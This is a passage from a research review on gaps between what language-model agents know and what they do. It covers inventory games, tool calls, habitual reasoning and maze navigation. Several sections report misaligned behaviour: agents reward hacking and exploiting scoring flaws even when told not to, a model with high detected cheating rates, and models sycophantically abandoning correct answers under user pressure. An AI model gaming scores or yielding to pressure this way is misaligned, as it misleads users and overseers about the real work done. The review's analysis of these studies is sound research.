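|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.40 | 0.62 | 26% | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.42 | 0.49 | 34% | 19% |
| Grok 4.5 | 87% | 0.32 | −0.13 | 24% | 12% |
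| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | 0.32 | −0.23 | 26% | 11% |

The models were almost equally good at noticing problems, but their costs differed widely. Grok and DeepSeek named problems slightly sooner than the other two models, yet on average they did worse than a rule that ignores all problems. This is good evidence that difficulty naming problems did not hold the models back.

The knowing-doing rate is much harder to interpret. Every model ran out of stock more often in weeks when it had named a problem than in weeks when it had missed one, probably because severe problems are easier to notice. A shortage can also result from an order placed weeks earlier. *STOCKTAKE* gives no comparable rate for the oracle, so it is unclear how many of these shortages a good manager would have avoided. The paper does not rank models by this rate, since a model can keep it low by overspending on protection.

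### What naming a problem proves

A model gets credit for knowing once its output identifies the right condition, even if it doesn't distinguish a short promotion from a long seasonal rise in demand. The right stock order depends on that distinction, so some apparent failures to act may be incomplete diagnoses.

A correct diagnosis also doesn't mean that the model knew what to do about the problem. *STOCKTAKE* describes a game in which Claude Sonnet 5 "freezes". Claude noticed congestion at the port in week 16 and skipped its next sea order. The port stayed congested until week 24, and by week 22 the warehouse was empty, with 104 units still on their way. Claude again ordered nothing, reasoning that "ordering more now would only add to an already oversized pipeline". Its action matched its stated reasoning, so if this was a mistake, Claude made it in planning.

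It may not have been a mistake that week. The port cleared in week 25, when only two weeks of the game remained and demand was averaging about 30 units a week. The 104 units were more than enough, and a new sea order would have arrived no earlier than they did. Claude's avoidable losses must have come from its earlier orders or from using too little air freight. It had no stock for four weeks in a row, which cost $660 to $823 a week.

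DeepSeek made the opposite error in a scenario where the canal closed for two weeks. It identified the closure correctly, but then fixed its freight rate for four weeks, flew in extra units, and ordered 80 more by sea when 117 were already in transit. It finished the game with a skill of −1.45. Claude also overspent at times. In each of the nine scenarios where it did worse than the simple rule, it spent more on air freight than the difference between their results, although about nine in ten of those air orders came during a real disruption.

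In 63% of the scenarios with serious quality problems, GPT-5.4 named the problems but never ordered a quality inspection. Many of these cases may not show a gap between knowing and doing, because the inspections probably weren't worth their $40 cost. An inspection rescues about 70% of defective units, and about 6% of units are defective when quality is at its worst, so inspecting an ordinary delivery of 20 would rescue an average of 0.84 units. Even if each rescued unit saved $15 in repairs and a $20 missed sale, the benefit would be only about $29.

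The same doubt applies to freight rates. In 87% of the scenarios with a price spike, GPT-5.4 never locked in a rate. Locking in keeps the current rate, so it helps mainly before the spike.

### When a model needs a tool

Many language-model agents can call a calculator or a search engine, and must decide when to do so. In earlier studies, people or a strong model labeled whether each question needed a tool. Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, argue that whether a question needs a tool depends on the model, since one model may reliably do a multiplication that another cannot.

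They therefore had each model answer every question ten times without a tool. The tool counted as necessary for that model if any of the ten answers was wrong, and as unnecessary otherwise. The questions were 4,000 arithmetic problems and the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, a test of factual reliability. The researchers then offered the model a calculator or a search tool and recorded whether the model called it. The table gives each outcome as a share of all questions.

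| Model | Arithmetic: needed, not called | Arithmetic: called, not needed | Arithmetic: total mismatch | TruthfulQA: total mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 3.5% | 38.2% | 41.7% | 31.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 14.5% | 12.0% | 26.5% | 41.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.1% | 8.4% | 38.5% | 30.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 39.0% | 15.0% | 54.0% | 32.8% |

A model that uses a calculator for a problem it can solve alone makes a less serious mistake than one that fails to use a calculator when it needs to. Unnecessary use is cautious and does little harm, and it accounts for almost all of Qwen3-8B's mismatch in arithmetic. The smallest Llama model's behaviour is harder to defend, because it called the calculator less often on problems where it needed one (25%) than on problems where it did not (31%).

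These figures show only that the models' calls did not match their abilities. To find out whether a model recognised its need, Cheng and colleagues looked at its activations, the lists of numbers that represent the text at each layer. They trained one linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of those numbers, to predict whether the model needed a tool, and another to predict whether it would call one.

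Both probes worked on questions they had not seen in training, though the first was weaker on TruthfulQA than on arithmetic. Cheng and colleagues treated the first probe's output as the model's recognition of its need. In the two models they traced, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, by far the largest group of errors were cases where the probe was right but the model's action was wrong. In many of these, the probe's prediction was near-certain. They conclude that the models fail mainly in turning recognition into action.

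The two probes also relied on almost unrelated activation patterns at the point where the model produces its next word fragment. The researchers think this explains the gap, but it may partly be the same finding in another form, since probes trained to predict two weakly related things tend to rely on different patterns.

In a further experiment, the researchers tested how well the first probe predicts need by forcing the model to call the tool whenever the probe predicted a need and never otherwise. Any remaining mismatch is then the probe's error. For comparison, the last column gives the mismatch that would result from banning the tool, calculated from the full set of questions.

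| Model and questions | Model's own choice | Choice forced by probe | Tool never used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, arithmetic | 41.6% | 9.4% | 14.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, TruthfulQA | 30.5% | 19.9% | 26.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, arithmetic | 37.8% | 14.8% | 40.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, TruthfulQA | 28.7% | 15.9% | 27.9% |

For Qwen3-8B in arithmetic, banning the calculator would achieve nearly as much as using the probe, so most of the improvement doesn't require information about individual questions. For Llama 3.1 8B, the probe does far better than a ban, so the model's activations contain useful information about which questions it will get wrong.

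A probe that predicts failure doesn't show that the model believes it needs help. Long multiplications are harder than short sums, so the probe could learn to predict failure from activations that represent only the problem's length and form. The researchers taught the probe to link these features to failure, and the model may never have made that link itself.

Cheng and colleagues tested whether the pattern found by the second probe affects behaviour. Shifting the activations along it reversed between 66% and 100% of the wrong decisions. They report no such test for the first probe and describe its results as correlational.

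### Which models acted against their own judgment

A model acts against its own judgment only if it judged that very action and still held that judgment when it acted. The studies differ on both points.

| Study | Evidence of knowledge | When the model produced it | Does it say which action is right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paglieri and colleagues | quiz answers | in a separate conversation | yes |
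| Ruoss and colleagues | general knowledge of the games | not recorded | no |
| *STOCKTAKE* | written reasons | with each order | no, it names the problem |
| Cheng and colleagues, probe | activations | just before the answer | only as the probe interprets them |
| Cheng and colleagues, direct question | a "yes" or "no" from the model | just before the answer | yes |

In the NetHack failures, the models did not use knowledge they had, and the same may be true of the tic-tac-toe failures. In stock management, the models did use their knowledge, but they often responded too weakly or too strongly. None of the three studies shows a model deciding on one action and taking another.

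The last row of the table is the closest parallel to the bandit experiment, where Gemma calculated which button was best before it pressed one. Cheng and colleagues first asked the model whether it needed a tool to answer a question, then gave it access to the tool and told it to answer the question. In arithmetic, the models went against what they had said about needing the tool in 2% to 5% of cases, except for Llama 3.2 3B, which did so in 20%. On TruthfulQA, the rates were 0% for Llama 3.1 8B, 10% for Llama 3.2 3B, 13% for Qwen3-8B and 36% for Qwen3-4B.

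Apart from Qwen3-4B on TruthfulQA, models that had just stated a judgment usually followed it, even though the judgments barely matched their actual need for a tool. Llama 3.1 8B's 0% is less impressive than it looks, because the model said "no" to every question and never searched. Asking for a judgment also changed between 18% and 49% of the models' decisions about whether to call a tool, compared with giving them only the question.

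Qwen3-4B contradicted itself on about 297 of the 817 factual questions, which makes it the best candidate outside bandit tasks for a model that acts against a judgment it has just made. This case is still uncertain, because the published rate combines cases where the model answered "yes" and didn't search with cases where it answered "no" and then searched. The model may also have read the instruction to answer the original request as a reason to reply directly, and so have been following the newer instruction.

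## Trained habits that compete with the reasoned answer

When a model states one judgment and then acts against it, as Qwen3-4B may have done on the factual questions, the cause may be habit. A language model can acquire habits from training, which fixes responses in its weights, or from the text it is reading, where a long run of the same action can make that action more likely. In either case, the habitual response appears whether or not it serves the present goal. Psychologists test for habit in animals by making a reward worthless and checking whether the animal keeps working for it.

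Habits differ in whether the action that overrides the reasoned answer has any appeal of its own. A greedy press in the button game has some appeal, because the button has given rewards before. It is less clear whether other habits involve temptation, which requires an option that is attractive at the moment of choice.

### Repeating the most frequent action

Schmied and colleagues tested whether models repeat an action merely because it is frequent. They used the game with ten coloured buttons and generated short histories of 2 to 10 random presses, then repeated the last press up to 100 times. The model wrote no reasoning. The researchers read off the probability it gave to each button as the next press, and summarised the ten probabilities as an entropy:

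H = −Σ p(a) log p(a).

With natural logarithms, the entropy is about 2.3 when all ten buttons are equally likely and 0 when the model is certain of one. A model that gives one button 91% and the others 1% each has an entropy of about 0.5.

They also classified the model's choices as "frequent" if it picked the most repeated button and "greedy" if it picked the tried button with the best reward. They counted a choice that fit both as greedy, so a "frequent" choice was always a poor one, because another button in the history had given a better reward.

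Gemma 2 2B made the frequent choice in 96% of cases. The share was already about 70% with ten repetitions or fewer, and the model grew more certain with more repetitions (a correlation of −0.67 between repetitions and entropy). Gemma 2 27B made the frequent choice in only 14% of cases, not far above the 10% expected from random pressing. It became less certain with more repetitions (a correlation of 0.61) and tended to choose greedily instead. Each figure rests on only 25 starting histories, five for each of five colours, but the difference between the two models is very large.

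This means mere repetition is unlikely to explain the gap in the main bandit experiment, which used the 27-billion-parameter model. In ordinary play the most frequent button is usually also the greedy one, because a player who keeps pressing the best-looking button makes it the most frequent. Green was both in Gemma's sample game. The artificial histories separated the two, and the larger model mostly did not choose the most frequent button. The smaller model did, but nobody asked it which button was best, so its result is evidence of a habit but not of a gap between knowing and doing.

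Researchers in imitation learning, where a model learns to reproduce an expert's recorded actions, call similar behaviour copycat bias. A driver who is braking usually keeps braking, so a model can match most of the recording by copying the previous action, without learning what the driver was reacting to. Language models also start by learning to predict recorded text. Schmied and colleagues suggest that frequency bias may be an artifact of this pre-training, or that small models may not be capable enough to avoid it. Comparing the two model sizes can't separate these explanations. But pre-training alone doesn't make the bias inevitable, since the larger model was also pre-trained, and further training on rewards weakens the bias in the smaller one.

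Whatever caused the repetition, the repeated button was a poor choice. It had given a lower reward than another button in the same history, and the player would learn almost nothing new by pressing it again.

### Returning to the familiar problem

Training can also make a whole line of reasoning habitual. In a classic puzzle, a pair of rabbits breeds and the population follows the Fibonacci sequence. In *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) made the rabbits "permanently infertile", so their number never changes. A reasoning model rejected this reading as trivial, assumed the infertility was temporary, and went back to the Fibonacci sequence. When another prompt stated that a puzzle was not the Tower of Hanoi, a well-known puzzle about moving disks between pegs, a model treated the statement as a typo.

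The researchers built 164 such problems. They made the first set by having a language model add unusual conditions to difficult mathematics problems, including some from the AIME, an American school competition. A stronger model and a human expert then discarded variants that were contradictory or left the answer unchanged, leaving 84 of the original 1,100. The other 80 were altered puzzles on ten themes, most with very simple solutions. Each tested model attempted every problem 16 times.

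A wrong answer could result from misreading the problem, so another language model judged whether the first 15 paragraphs of each attempt reflected the altered condition. The table shows the share of correct answers among the attempts that passed this check. The DeepSeek row compares two separate models, V3 without extended reasoning and R1 with it.

| Model | Altered AIME, no extended reasoning | Altered AIME, extended reasoning | Altered puzzles, no extended reasoning | Altered puzzles, extended reasoning |
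|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 45% | 33% | 74% | 38% |
| Qwen3-235B | 46% | 24% | 74% | 38% |
| DeepSeek V3 / R1 | 55% | 49% | 66% | 52% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59% | 50% | 70% | 69% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 58% | 57% | 80% | 66% |

Extended reasoning roughly halved the Qwen models' scores on the puzzles but made almost no difference to Gemini's. In the check, Qwen3-32B noticed the altered condition in 96% of its puzzle attempts with extended reasoning, up from 84% without it, even though it followed the condition less often.

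Qwen3-32B with extended reasoning solved 75% of the original AIME problems and 33% of the altered ones. Habit does not explain every remaining error, and the new conditions may have made the problems harder. Jang and colleagues found more direct evidence of habit by measuring whether each paragraph of the reasoning was more similar to the solution of the original problem or to that of the altered one. In attempts that ended in a wrong answer, the share of paragraphs closer to the original solution grew as the reasoning went on. Accuracy fell sharply only after this share reached about 40%.

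The model changed the rabbit problem during its reasoning, and its answer followed from the changed version. The habit shaped the reasoning, so the model didn't act against its own conclusion. This differs from Gemma's greedy press, which went against the values it had just calculated.

Giving the familiar solution is sometimes reasonable, because people misquote well-known problems, and Jang and colleagues accept that suspecting a mistake by the user is not wrong in itself. But such suspicion explains only part of the failure. When the researchers told Qwen3-32B that the problem contained no typos and that it had to follow the instructions, its score on the altered AIME problems rose only from 33% to between 38% and 45%, depending on the wording.

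The habit is also linked to a useful skill. When the researchers cut off the model's reasoning after 2,000 tokens, its score on the altered AIME problems rose to 54%, but its score on the originals fell from 75% to 31%. All these rates are for models from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

### Giving way to the user

Developers train language models partly on human ratings, which can reward agreeing with the user over being right. Researchers call the resulting tendency sycophancy. A model that changes its answer under pressure is weak evidence of sycophancy if it could not answer correctly to begin with, so in *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs*, Pokharel and Agrawal (2026) first recorded whether each model answered correctly without pressure.

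They tested Llama 3.1 8B-Instruct, Qwen 2.5 7B-Instruct and GPT 5.4 mini on 100 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA and 100 from GlobalMMLU, a test of academic knowledge. Each question appeared in English, Spanish, French, Russian, Chinese and Japanese. The simulated user then objected in one of four ways:

- saying that the answer was incorrect and telling the model to reconsider;
- saying that most people disagreed;
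- doubting the answer and asking whether the model was sure;
- doubting the answer and adding that it would mean a lot if the model reconsidered.

None of the objections proposed a different answer. Each row of the table covers 2,400 trials.

| Model and questions | Right, then changed (all trials) | Wrong, then changed (all trials) | Share of right answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, TruthfulQA | 23% | 41% | 49% |
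| Llama, GlobalMMLU | 32% | 42% | 64% |
| Qwen, TruthfulQA | 23% | 27% | 35% |
| Qwen, GlobalMMLU | 28% | 24% | 42% |
| GPT, TruthfulQA | 17% | 15% | 21% |
| GPT, GlobalMMLU | 19% | 14% | 23% |

Once Llama had answered correctly, it gave way in about half to nearly two thirds of cases. Pokharel and Agrawal write at one point that it does so a quarter to a third of the time, but those figures are shares of all trials, including those Llama had not answered correctly.

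Some of the right answers must have been lucky guesses, because GlobalMMLU questions have four options and random guessing is right a quarter of the time. If Llama had either learned the answer to a question or guessed at random, its accuracy of about 50% implies that a third of its right answers were guesses. Even if it later changed all of those guesses, it must also have changed nearly half of the answers it had learned. By the same calculation, GPT 5.4 mini changed at least 16% of the answers it had learned.

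Qwen's results also show that weak knowledge is not the whole explanation. On TruthfulQA it was right more often in English (70%) than in Japanese (60%), yet it gave up 64% of its right answers in English and only 10% in Japanese.

The models had some reason to change their answers, because a user's objection is normally evidence of a mistake. In this experiment it was not, since the user objected to right and wrong answers alike, but the models could not detect this. When they changed a wrong answer, the new answer was right in 40% to 45% of cases. Even so, on GlobalMMLU, GPT 5.4 mini lost about three right answers for every one it gained.

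The four kinds of pressure help distinguish weighing evidence from simple compliance. GPT 5.4 mini abandoned 39% of its right answers on TruthfulQA and 48% on GlobalMMLU when the user flatly called them incorrect, but no more than 18% under any other kind of pressure. The flat statement is the strongest claim that the answer is wrong, so GPT's pattern looks partly like a response to evidence. Llama's pattern does not, because an emotional appeal with little bearing on which answer is correct had a large effect. Llama gave up 39% of its right answers on TruthfulQA and 50% on GlobalMMLU when the user only expressed doubt, but 60% and 76% when the user added the appeal. The same addition raised GPT's rate by only three or four points.

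These trials did not require the models to reason before answering, so the right answers they abandoned were often not reasoned ones. When Pokharel and Agrawal told the models to think step by step under pressure, the share of right answers the models abandoned fell by 13 to 33 percentage points.

### Exploiting the score

Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the task or its scoring instead of doing what the user wanted. Ignorance of the user's intent explains this poorly in current models. It could explain the behavior of older systems, such as a program that was trained to collect points in a boat-racing game and had no representation of the purpose of a race.

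METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, gave programming and research tasks to o3, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (METR, 2025) reports that o3 reward hacked, meaning it raised its score without doing the task as intended, in 0.7% of runs on one large set of tasks. On a second set, where o3 had access to the whole scoring program, the rate was roughly 30%, more than 43 times as high. On one task in that set, o3 eventually reward hacked in every run.

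After o3 had produced one such plan, METR asked whether the plan adhered to the user's intention. o3 answered "no" 10 times out of 10, though for some other tasks it reliably answered "yes". Because METR asked only afterwards, the answers, like those to the NetHack quiz, do not show what o3 had recognised when it chose the plan.

Instructions given beforehand are a better test because the user's wishes are then in the model's context as it plans. METR added four instructions to one task and ran each 20 times. Telling o3 to solve the task as intended, or not to cheat, had almost no effect, and it still planned an exploit in most runs. It did so in 14 of 20 runs when the prompt said the task would help scientists with research that had real-world consequences.

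METR points out that o3 received no reward for its scores in these tests. According to METR, training had reinforced whatever earned high scores, and the behaviour carried over to tasks that resembled the training. This fits a trained habit, but o3 could often see the scoring program, so it may also have been pursuing a goal that the task suggested.

Newer agents do the same even when an instruction forbids it. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) gave seven agents machine-learning tasks with an optional shortcut that raised the visible score but didn't help on hidden data. Language-model judges found that the agents had exploited the shortcut in 57.1% of runs. The rate was 60.2% when the prompt only asked for a high score and 54.0% when it also warned against such shortcuts. The main exception was GPT-5.4, whose rate fell from 62% to 38% with the warning.

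Prasad and colleagues also looked for signs that the agents recognised what they were doing. For six of the seven, they found such signs in at least 88% of the runs that both judges had classed as reward hacking. But the agents that recognised the shortcut didn't always describe it as wrong. DeepSeek V4 Pro usually presented it as a successful strategy, whereas o3 had written that its plan was not what the user wanted.

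*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) describes models that acknowledge the rules of a game, dismiss the legitimate options and then break the rules. It also reports that models that cheat once almost always cheat again in the same run, and takes this as a sign of intent. The repetition makes an accident unlikely, but a habit would also lead a model to cheat repeatedly.

The behaviour persists in more recent models. METR (2026) reported in June that GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model it had tested with its usual agent program. METR tried to estimate the length of tasks, in human working time, that the model could complete with a 50% success rate. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR adds that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats.

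When an agent is choosing how to do a task, an exploit is attractive because it can bring a higher score on the task's metric, often for less work. The agents tested by Prasad and colleagues seem to have responded to this. They exploited the shortcut in 71% of runs with 100 rows of data but in 48% with 100,000, probably because honest methods work better with more data. The rate didn't fall on the task where the shortcut remained the easiest way to a high score. A reflex that ignored rewards probably wouldn't vary this way.

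People who attempted METR's tasks had a similar incentive, because they earned money for high scores. METR knows of only one case in which a person exploited a task the way the models did, although people also had simpler ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late.

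## How reasoning does and does not settle the action

A trained habit could override a model's reasoning after the model has worked out a better action. It could also determine the action before the reasoning begins, so that the model argues for a choice it has already made. The finished text can look the same in both cases. To tell them apart, researchers have to find out what the model would do at each point in its reasoning.

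Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, did this with gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model with about 20 billion parameters. The model moved through a 9×9 text maze with 39 open cells, where it had to pick up a key, pass through a locked door and reach a goal. At each step it saw the whole maze and whether it held the key, but not its earlier moves. It wrote its reasoning and then moved left, right, up or down. The researchers recorded 3,194 decisions across 200 runs.

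The maze is easier to interpret than the bandit task. The model is given the whole maze, so it doesn't need to explore, and a shortest-path program can compute the best moves exactly.

### Splitting the regret of a move

Okcu and colleagues asked whether each move made sense given which state the model believed it was in and which states it preferred. A state consists of the model's cell, whether it has the key, and whether the door is open. They estimated the model's beliefs with probes, which turned its activations into a probability for every possible state. They estimated its preferences with inverse reinforcement learning, a method that finds the values that would best explain a set of choices. They gave every state a value, assumed that the model tends to move to states with higher values, and adjusted the values until they fit its moves.

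They then calculated the model's regret, which is the value it could expect to lose by its move, and split it into two parts. Let Q(s, a) be the value of the state reached by making move a in state s, and let aₜ be the move the model made. E is the average over the states the model might be in, weighted by the model's belief in each.

R = maxₐ E[ Q(s, a) ] − E[ Q(s, aₜ) ]

I = E[ maxₐ Q(s, a) ] − maxₐ E[ Q(s, a) ]

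R, the belief-action gap, is the value the model loses by not making the best single move under its own belief. A high R means that the model isn't acting on the information it has. I is the value of knowing the state exactly before moving, so it is high when the model lacks useful information.

Suppose the model could be in either of two cells, and only two moves matter.

| | Probability | Value of going up | Value of going right |
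|---|---|---|---|
| First cell | 75% | 10 | 2 |
| Second cell | 25% | 4 | 8 |
| Expected value | | 8.5 | 3.5 |

Going up is worth 8.5 on average and going right is worth 3.5. The model goes right, so R is 8.5 − 3.5 = 5. If the model could identify its cell, it would go up from the first cell and right from the second. Those choices are worth 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 8 = 9.5 on average, so I is 9.5 − 8.5 = 1. The total regret is 5 + 1 = 6.

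As a baseline, the researchers also made the model choose a move without reasoning first. The table gives averages over all 3,194 decisions, except for the last row, which covers only states that were not used to train the probes.

| | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| R (belief-action gap) | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| I (value of knowing the state) | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| Total expected regret | 0.681 | 0.582 |
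| Probe names the exact cell | 34.8% | 13.1% |

### Whether reasoning closed the gap

Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning made the model's moves more consistent with its beliefs but did not make those beliefs more precise. But less precise beliefs alone can lower R. If the probabilities in the example change from 75% and 25% to 60% and 40%, and the model still goes right, R falls from 5 to 3.2 and I rises from 1 to 1.6. The move in the example is exactly as bad as before, even though R and I changed in the same directions as the measured values.

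The researchers also compared only the 2,465 decisions in which every probe's top guess was correct both times, and R still fell, from 0.514 to 0.288. This comparison doesn't remove the problem, because the probes' probabilities were more spread out after reasoning in these decisions too.

The model may not have become less sure of its position. The probes used only the last three tokens of the prompt or of the reasoning, and by the end of the reasoning those tokens probably carry more information about the move than about the maze. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study of the same model in similar mazes, found that reasoning shifted the model's activations from spatial information towards the next action.

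The values are the weakest part of the measurement. The researchers inferred them from the model's moves and then used them to judge the same kind of moves. In states left out of the fitting, the values predicted 45.2% of the moves after reasoning and 29.2% before. Random guessing among four moves would get 25%. A large R may therefore mean that the fitted values are wrong rather than that the model acted against its preferences. In key-and-door mazes, Arghal and colleagues found that 98.7% of the model's moves were optimal. If the model did about as well here, mistakes in the task cannot explain most of the remaining R.

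In a separate maze with four rooms, Okcu and colleagues fitted the same kind of values to the moves of a shortest-path program. Accuracy rose from 45.4% to 96.0%, which they take as a sign that the activations contain a clearer ranking of the moves than the model's behaviour shows. But as with the probe for tool use, the researchers supplied the right answers during training. A program's moves are also easier to predict than this model's, because the model chose partly at random.

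Three failures don't raise these difficulties, because walking into a wall is pointless whatever the fitted values are. In each case, the model chose a blocked direction, but when asked about the same maze in a separate query, it correctly answered that there was a wall there. The researchers selected these cases because they were failures, and call them illustrative. The model answered 93.9% of such questions correctly across a wider set of 33 difficult states, so its three correct answers are unsurprising. Like the answers to the NetHack quiz, they don't show what the model had registered when it acted.

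### When the action settles

To track how 1,276 decisions formed, Okcu and colleagues cut the reasoning off at up to 80 points per decision, made the model answer immediately, and recorded the probability of each move. The settling point is the earliest point after which the most probable move no longer changes.

The median settling point was 49% of the way through the reasoning. Before that, the most probable move changed six times on average. The move the model eventually made had an average probability of 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning and 0.92 in the last quarter. So in a typical decision, the model's preference changed during the first half of the reasoning and stayed the same for about the last half.

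For 753 of the decisions, the researchers could also identify where the model stated its decision in the text. In all but one of them, the preference settled first, with a median lead of 523 tokens. This figure exaggerates the delay because a stated decision must be a concluding sentence that names the move, with no later sentence mentioning a different one. If the model decides to go up and later remarks that it could also have gone left, the first statement doesn't count.

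By a looser measure, though, the model was usually already discussing moves in its text when its preference settled. It first mentioned any candidate move at a median of 30% of the way through, and only 37% of decisions settled before that first mention.

The preference can also change for the worse without any obvious factual mistake. The researchers asked the model six questions at each point, about the four neighbouring cells, the key and the door. In 161 cases, its preferred move changed from an optimal one to a worse one, and in 66 of these all six answers remained correct. These six facts do not determine the shortest route, so the model may have made a planning error that the questions did not cover.

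What the model writes after the settling point may still be useful, just as checking a sum is worthwhile even when the answer was already correct. No one can recognise the settling point when it occurs. Even when the eventual move had a probability above 90%, the preference still had a 9% chance of changing again before the end.

### Changing the text and changing the activations

Changing the reasoning often changes the move, so the reasoning is more than a commentary. Okcu and colleagues tested this by pairing the prompt from one decision with the beginning of the reasoning from another that had ended in a different move. Across 396 such pairs, the move that matched the borrowed reasoning had an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67, depending on how much of the reasoning they used, compared with 0.13 to 0.17 for the move that matched the prompt. An instruction to disregard the borrowed reasoning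 changed the choice in only 5.8% of cases.

These pairs seem not to have been typical. The first tenth of the borrowed reasoning was enough to give its move a probability of about 0.6, whereas in ordinary decisions the eventual move had a probability of only 0.35 over that stretch. The early reasoning mostly describes the maze, so the borrowed text may also have worked partly by misleading the model about its position.

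In a second test, the researchers added a sentence written as if the model had rechecked the maze and found its second choice correct. The model then switched to that choice in every case where the eventual move had a probability below 0.7, and in 62.5% of cases where it had a probability of at least 0.95. A similar sentence that named no move changed the model's preference in only 9.6% of cases. However, the test made switching more likely because the model had to answer immediately and couldn't reason further and notice the mistake.

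Both tests show that the text can redirect the move, but not that the model's own text usually does so. Normally the same network produces both the reasoning and the preference, so the two could agree without one causing the other.

Editing the activations had much less effect. The researchers edited activations at the last 12 tokens of the reasoning, where a classifier could estimate fairly well how settled the model's choice was. Adding an activation pattern associated with a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, as often as adding a random pattern of the same size did. Replacing the activations of all 12 tokens with those from another decision produced the intended move in 20.8% of cases.

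This failure contrasts with earlier work on bandits. In *Controlling Large Language Model Agents with Entropic Activation Steering*, Rahn, D'Oro and Bellemare (2024) had an open model, Mixtral-8x7B, play a game with two buttons. The model soon stuck to one button, even when both had the same average reward. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes each word choice more random, hardly changed this.

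The researchers then sampled 25 responses to each prompt to see how varied the model's choices were. They averaged the activations from many prompts, giving more weight to prompts with more varied choices. When they added the resulting pattern to the activations while the model wrote, its choices became much more varied, and its reasoning contained more words such as "uncertainty" and "volatile". A shuffled copy of the pattern had no effect. The pattern also worked when the prompt described slot machines instead of buttons.

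Rahn and colleagues had an easier task because they only had to make the choices more varied, not produce a particular one. They applied their pattern to every token as the model wrote its reasoning, so it may have changed the choice by changing the text. Okcu and colleagues edited the activations only after the text was complete.

Studies of tool use partly support this explanation. In *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026), adding or subtracting a pattern throughout the response at the strongest setting changed whether models called a tool in 11% to 79% of cases. The effect on Qwen3-4B was larger when the model reasoned first. On one benchmark, the pattern caused a tool call in 62% of cases with reasoning and 29% without it.

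The text cannot be the whole explanation, since steering also had some effect without reasoning. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) reports that a single pattern can induce or suppress tool calls in seven models, and in its basic setting the call is the first thing the model writes. Whether to call a tool is a yes-or-no decision that may have one common direction in the activations, while the right move in a maze depends on the position and so may not.

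The design of gpt-oss-20b is a less convincing explanation. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only part of the network, and Esakkiraja and colleagues left it out of their steering tests because they thought it needed a different technique. But Mixtral is also a mixture-of-experts model, and steering worked on it.

### Information that does not predict the outcome

Finding information in a model's activations therefore doesn't show that the information controls what the model does. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) replaced the result of one step in multi-step arithmetic problems with a wrong number and let five model variants of 3 to 8 billion parameters continue. A probe distinguished the altered problems from the originals with a score above 0.98, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The same probe scored between 0.47 and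 0.53 at predicting which altered problems would end in a newly wrong answer.

None of the 258 responses examined from each model without extended reasoning expressed doubt. The researchers describe these models as knowing about the error but not saying so. That description may be too generous because, as with the tool-use probe, the pattern need not represent that something is wrong. When the researchers had the models recalculate the altered step, the probe signalled an error much less often, but accuracy hardly improved.

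The failure to predict outcomes is also less surprising given that every problem in that test contained an error, since a probe trained to detect errors would not be expected to score some of them much higher than others. The models without extended reasoning also solved only 23% to 31% of the unaltered problems, so the error could turn few correct answers into wrong ones. Goel and colleagues claim only that the information is readable, not that it affects the answer.

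### Answers that settle early

In other tasks, more of the reasoning seems to come after the answer is fixed. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave multiple-choice questions to two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. At many points in the reasoning, they predicted the model's final answer in three ways: by using a probe, by forcing the model to answer, and by asking another language model that had read only the text so far.

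On MMLU-Redux, whose questions mostly test recall, the probe and the forced answers were highly accurate from the start, long before the reader of the text could tell the answer. In 215 of 522 responses, the probe estimated DeepSeek-R1's certainty at 90% or more throughout. On GPQA-Diamond, whose harder science questions require several steps, all three methods began near chance. For DeepSeek-R1 they improved at almost the same rate, and for GPT-OSS the difference between them shrank but did not disappear. Reasoning is therefore more likely to be for show when the model could have answered without it.

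Difficulty only partly explains how early an answer settles. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) excluded problems that a model answered correctly without reasoning and still found long stretches of text after the answer had settled. For gpt-oss-20b, the sentence that raised the model's confidence most came 43% to 68% of the way through the text, depending on the task, which is similar to the maze result. For a Gemma 4 model, it came after only 13% to 23%.

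They also changed numbers in gpt-oss-20b's solutions to difficult mathematics problems, either up to that sentence or after it.

| Share of numbers changed | Answer unchanged, earlier numbers altered | Answer unchanged, later numbers altered |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The earlier text clearly matters more, but the comparison exaggerates the difference. When Scalena and colleagues altered the earlier numbers, they also removed all the later text, which might have helped the model recover. And when half of the later numbers were wrong, the answer changed in 28% of cases, so they overstate their case when they say this text has little or no influence.

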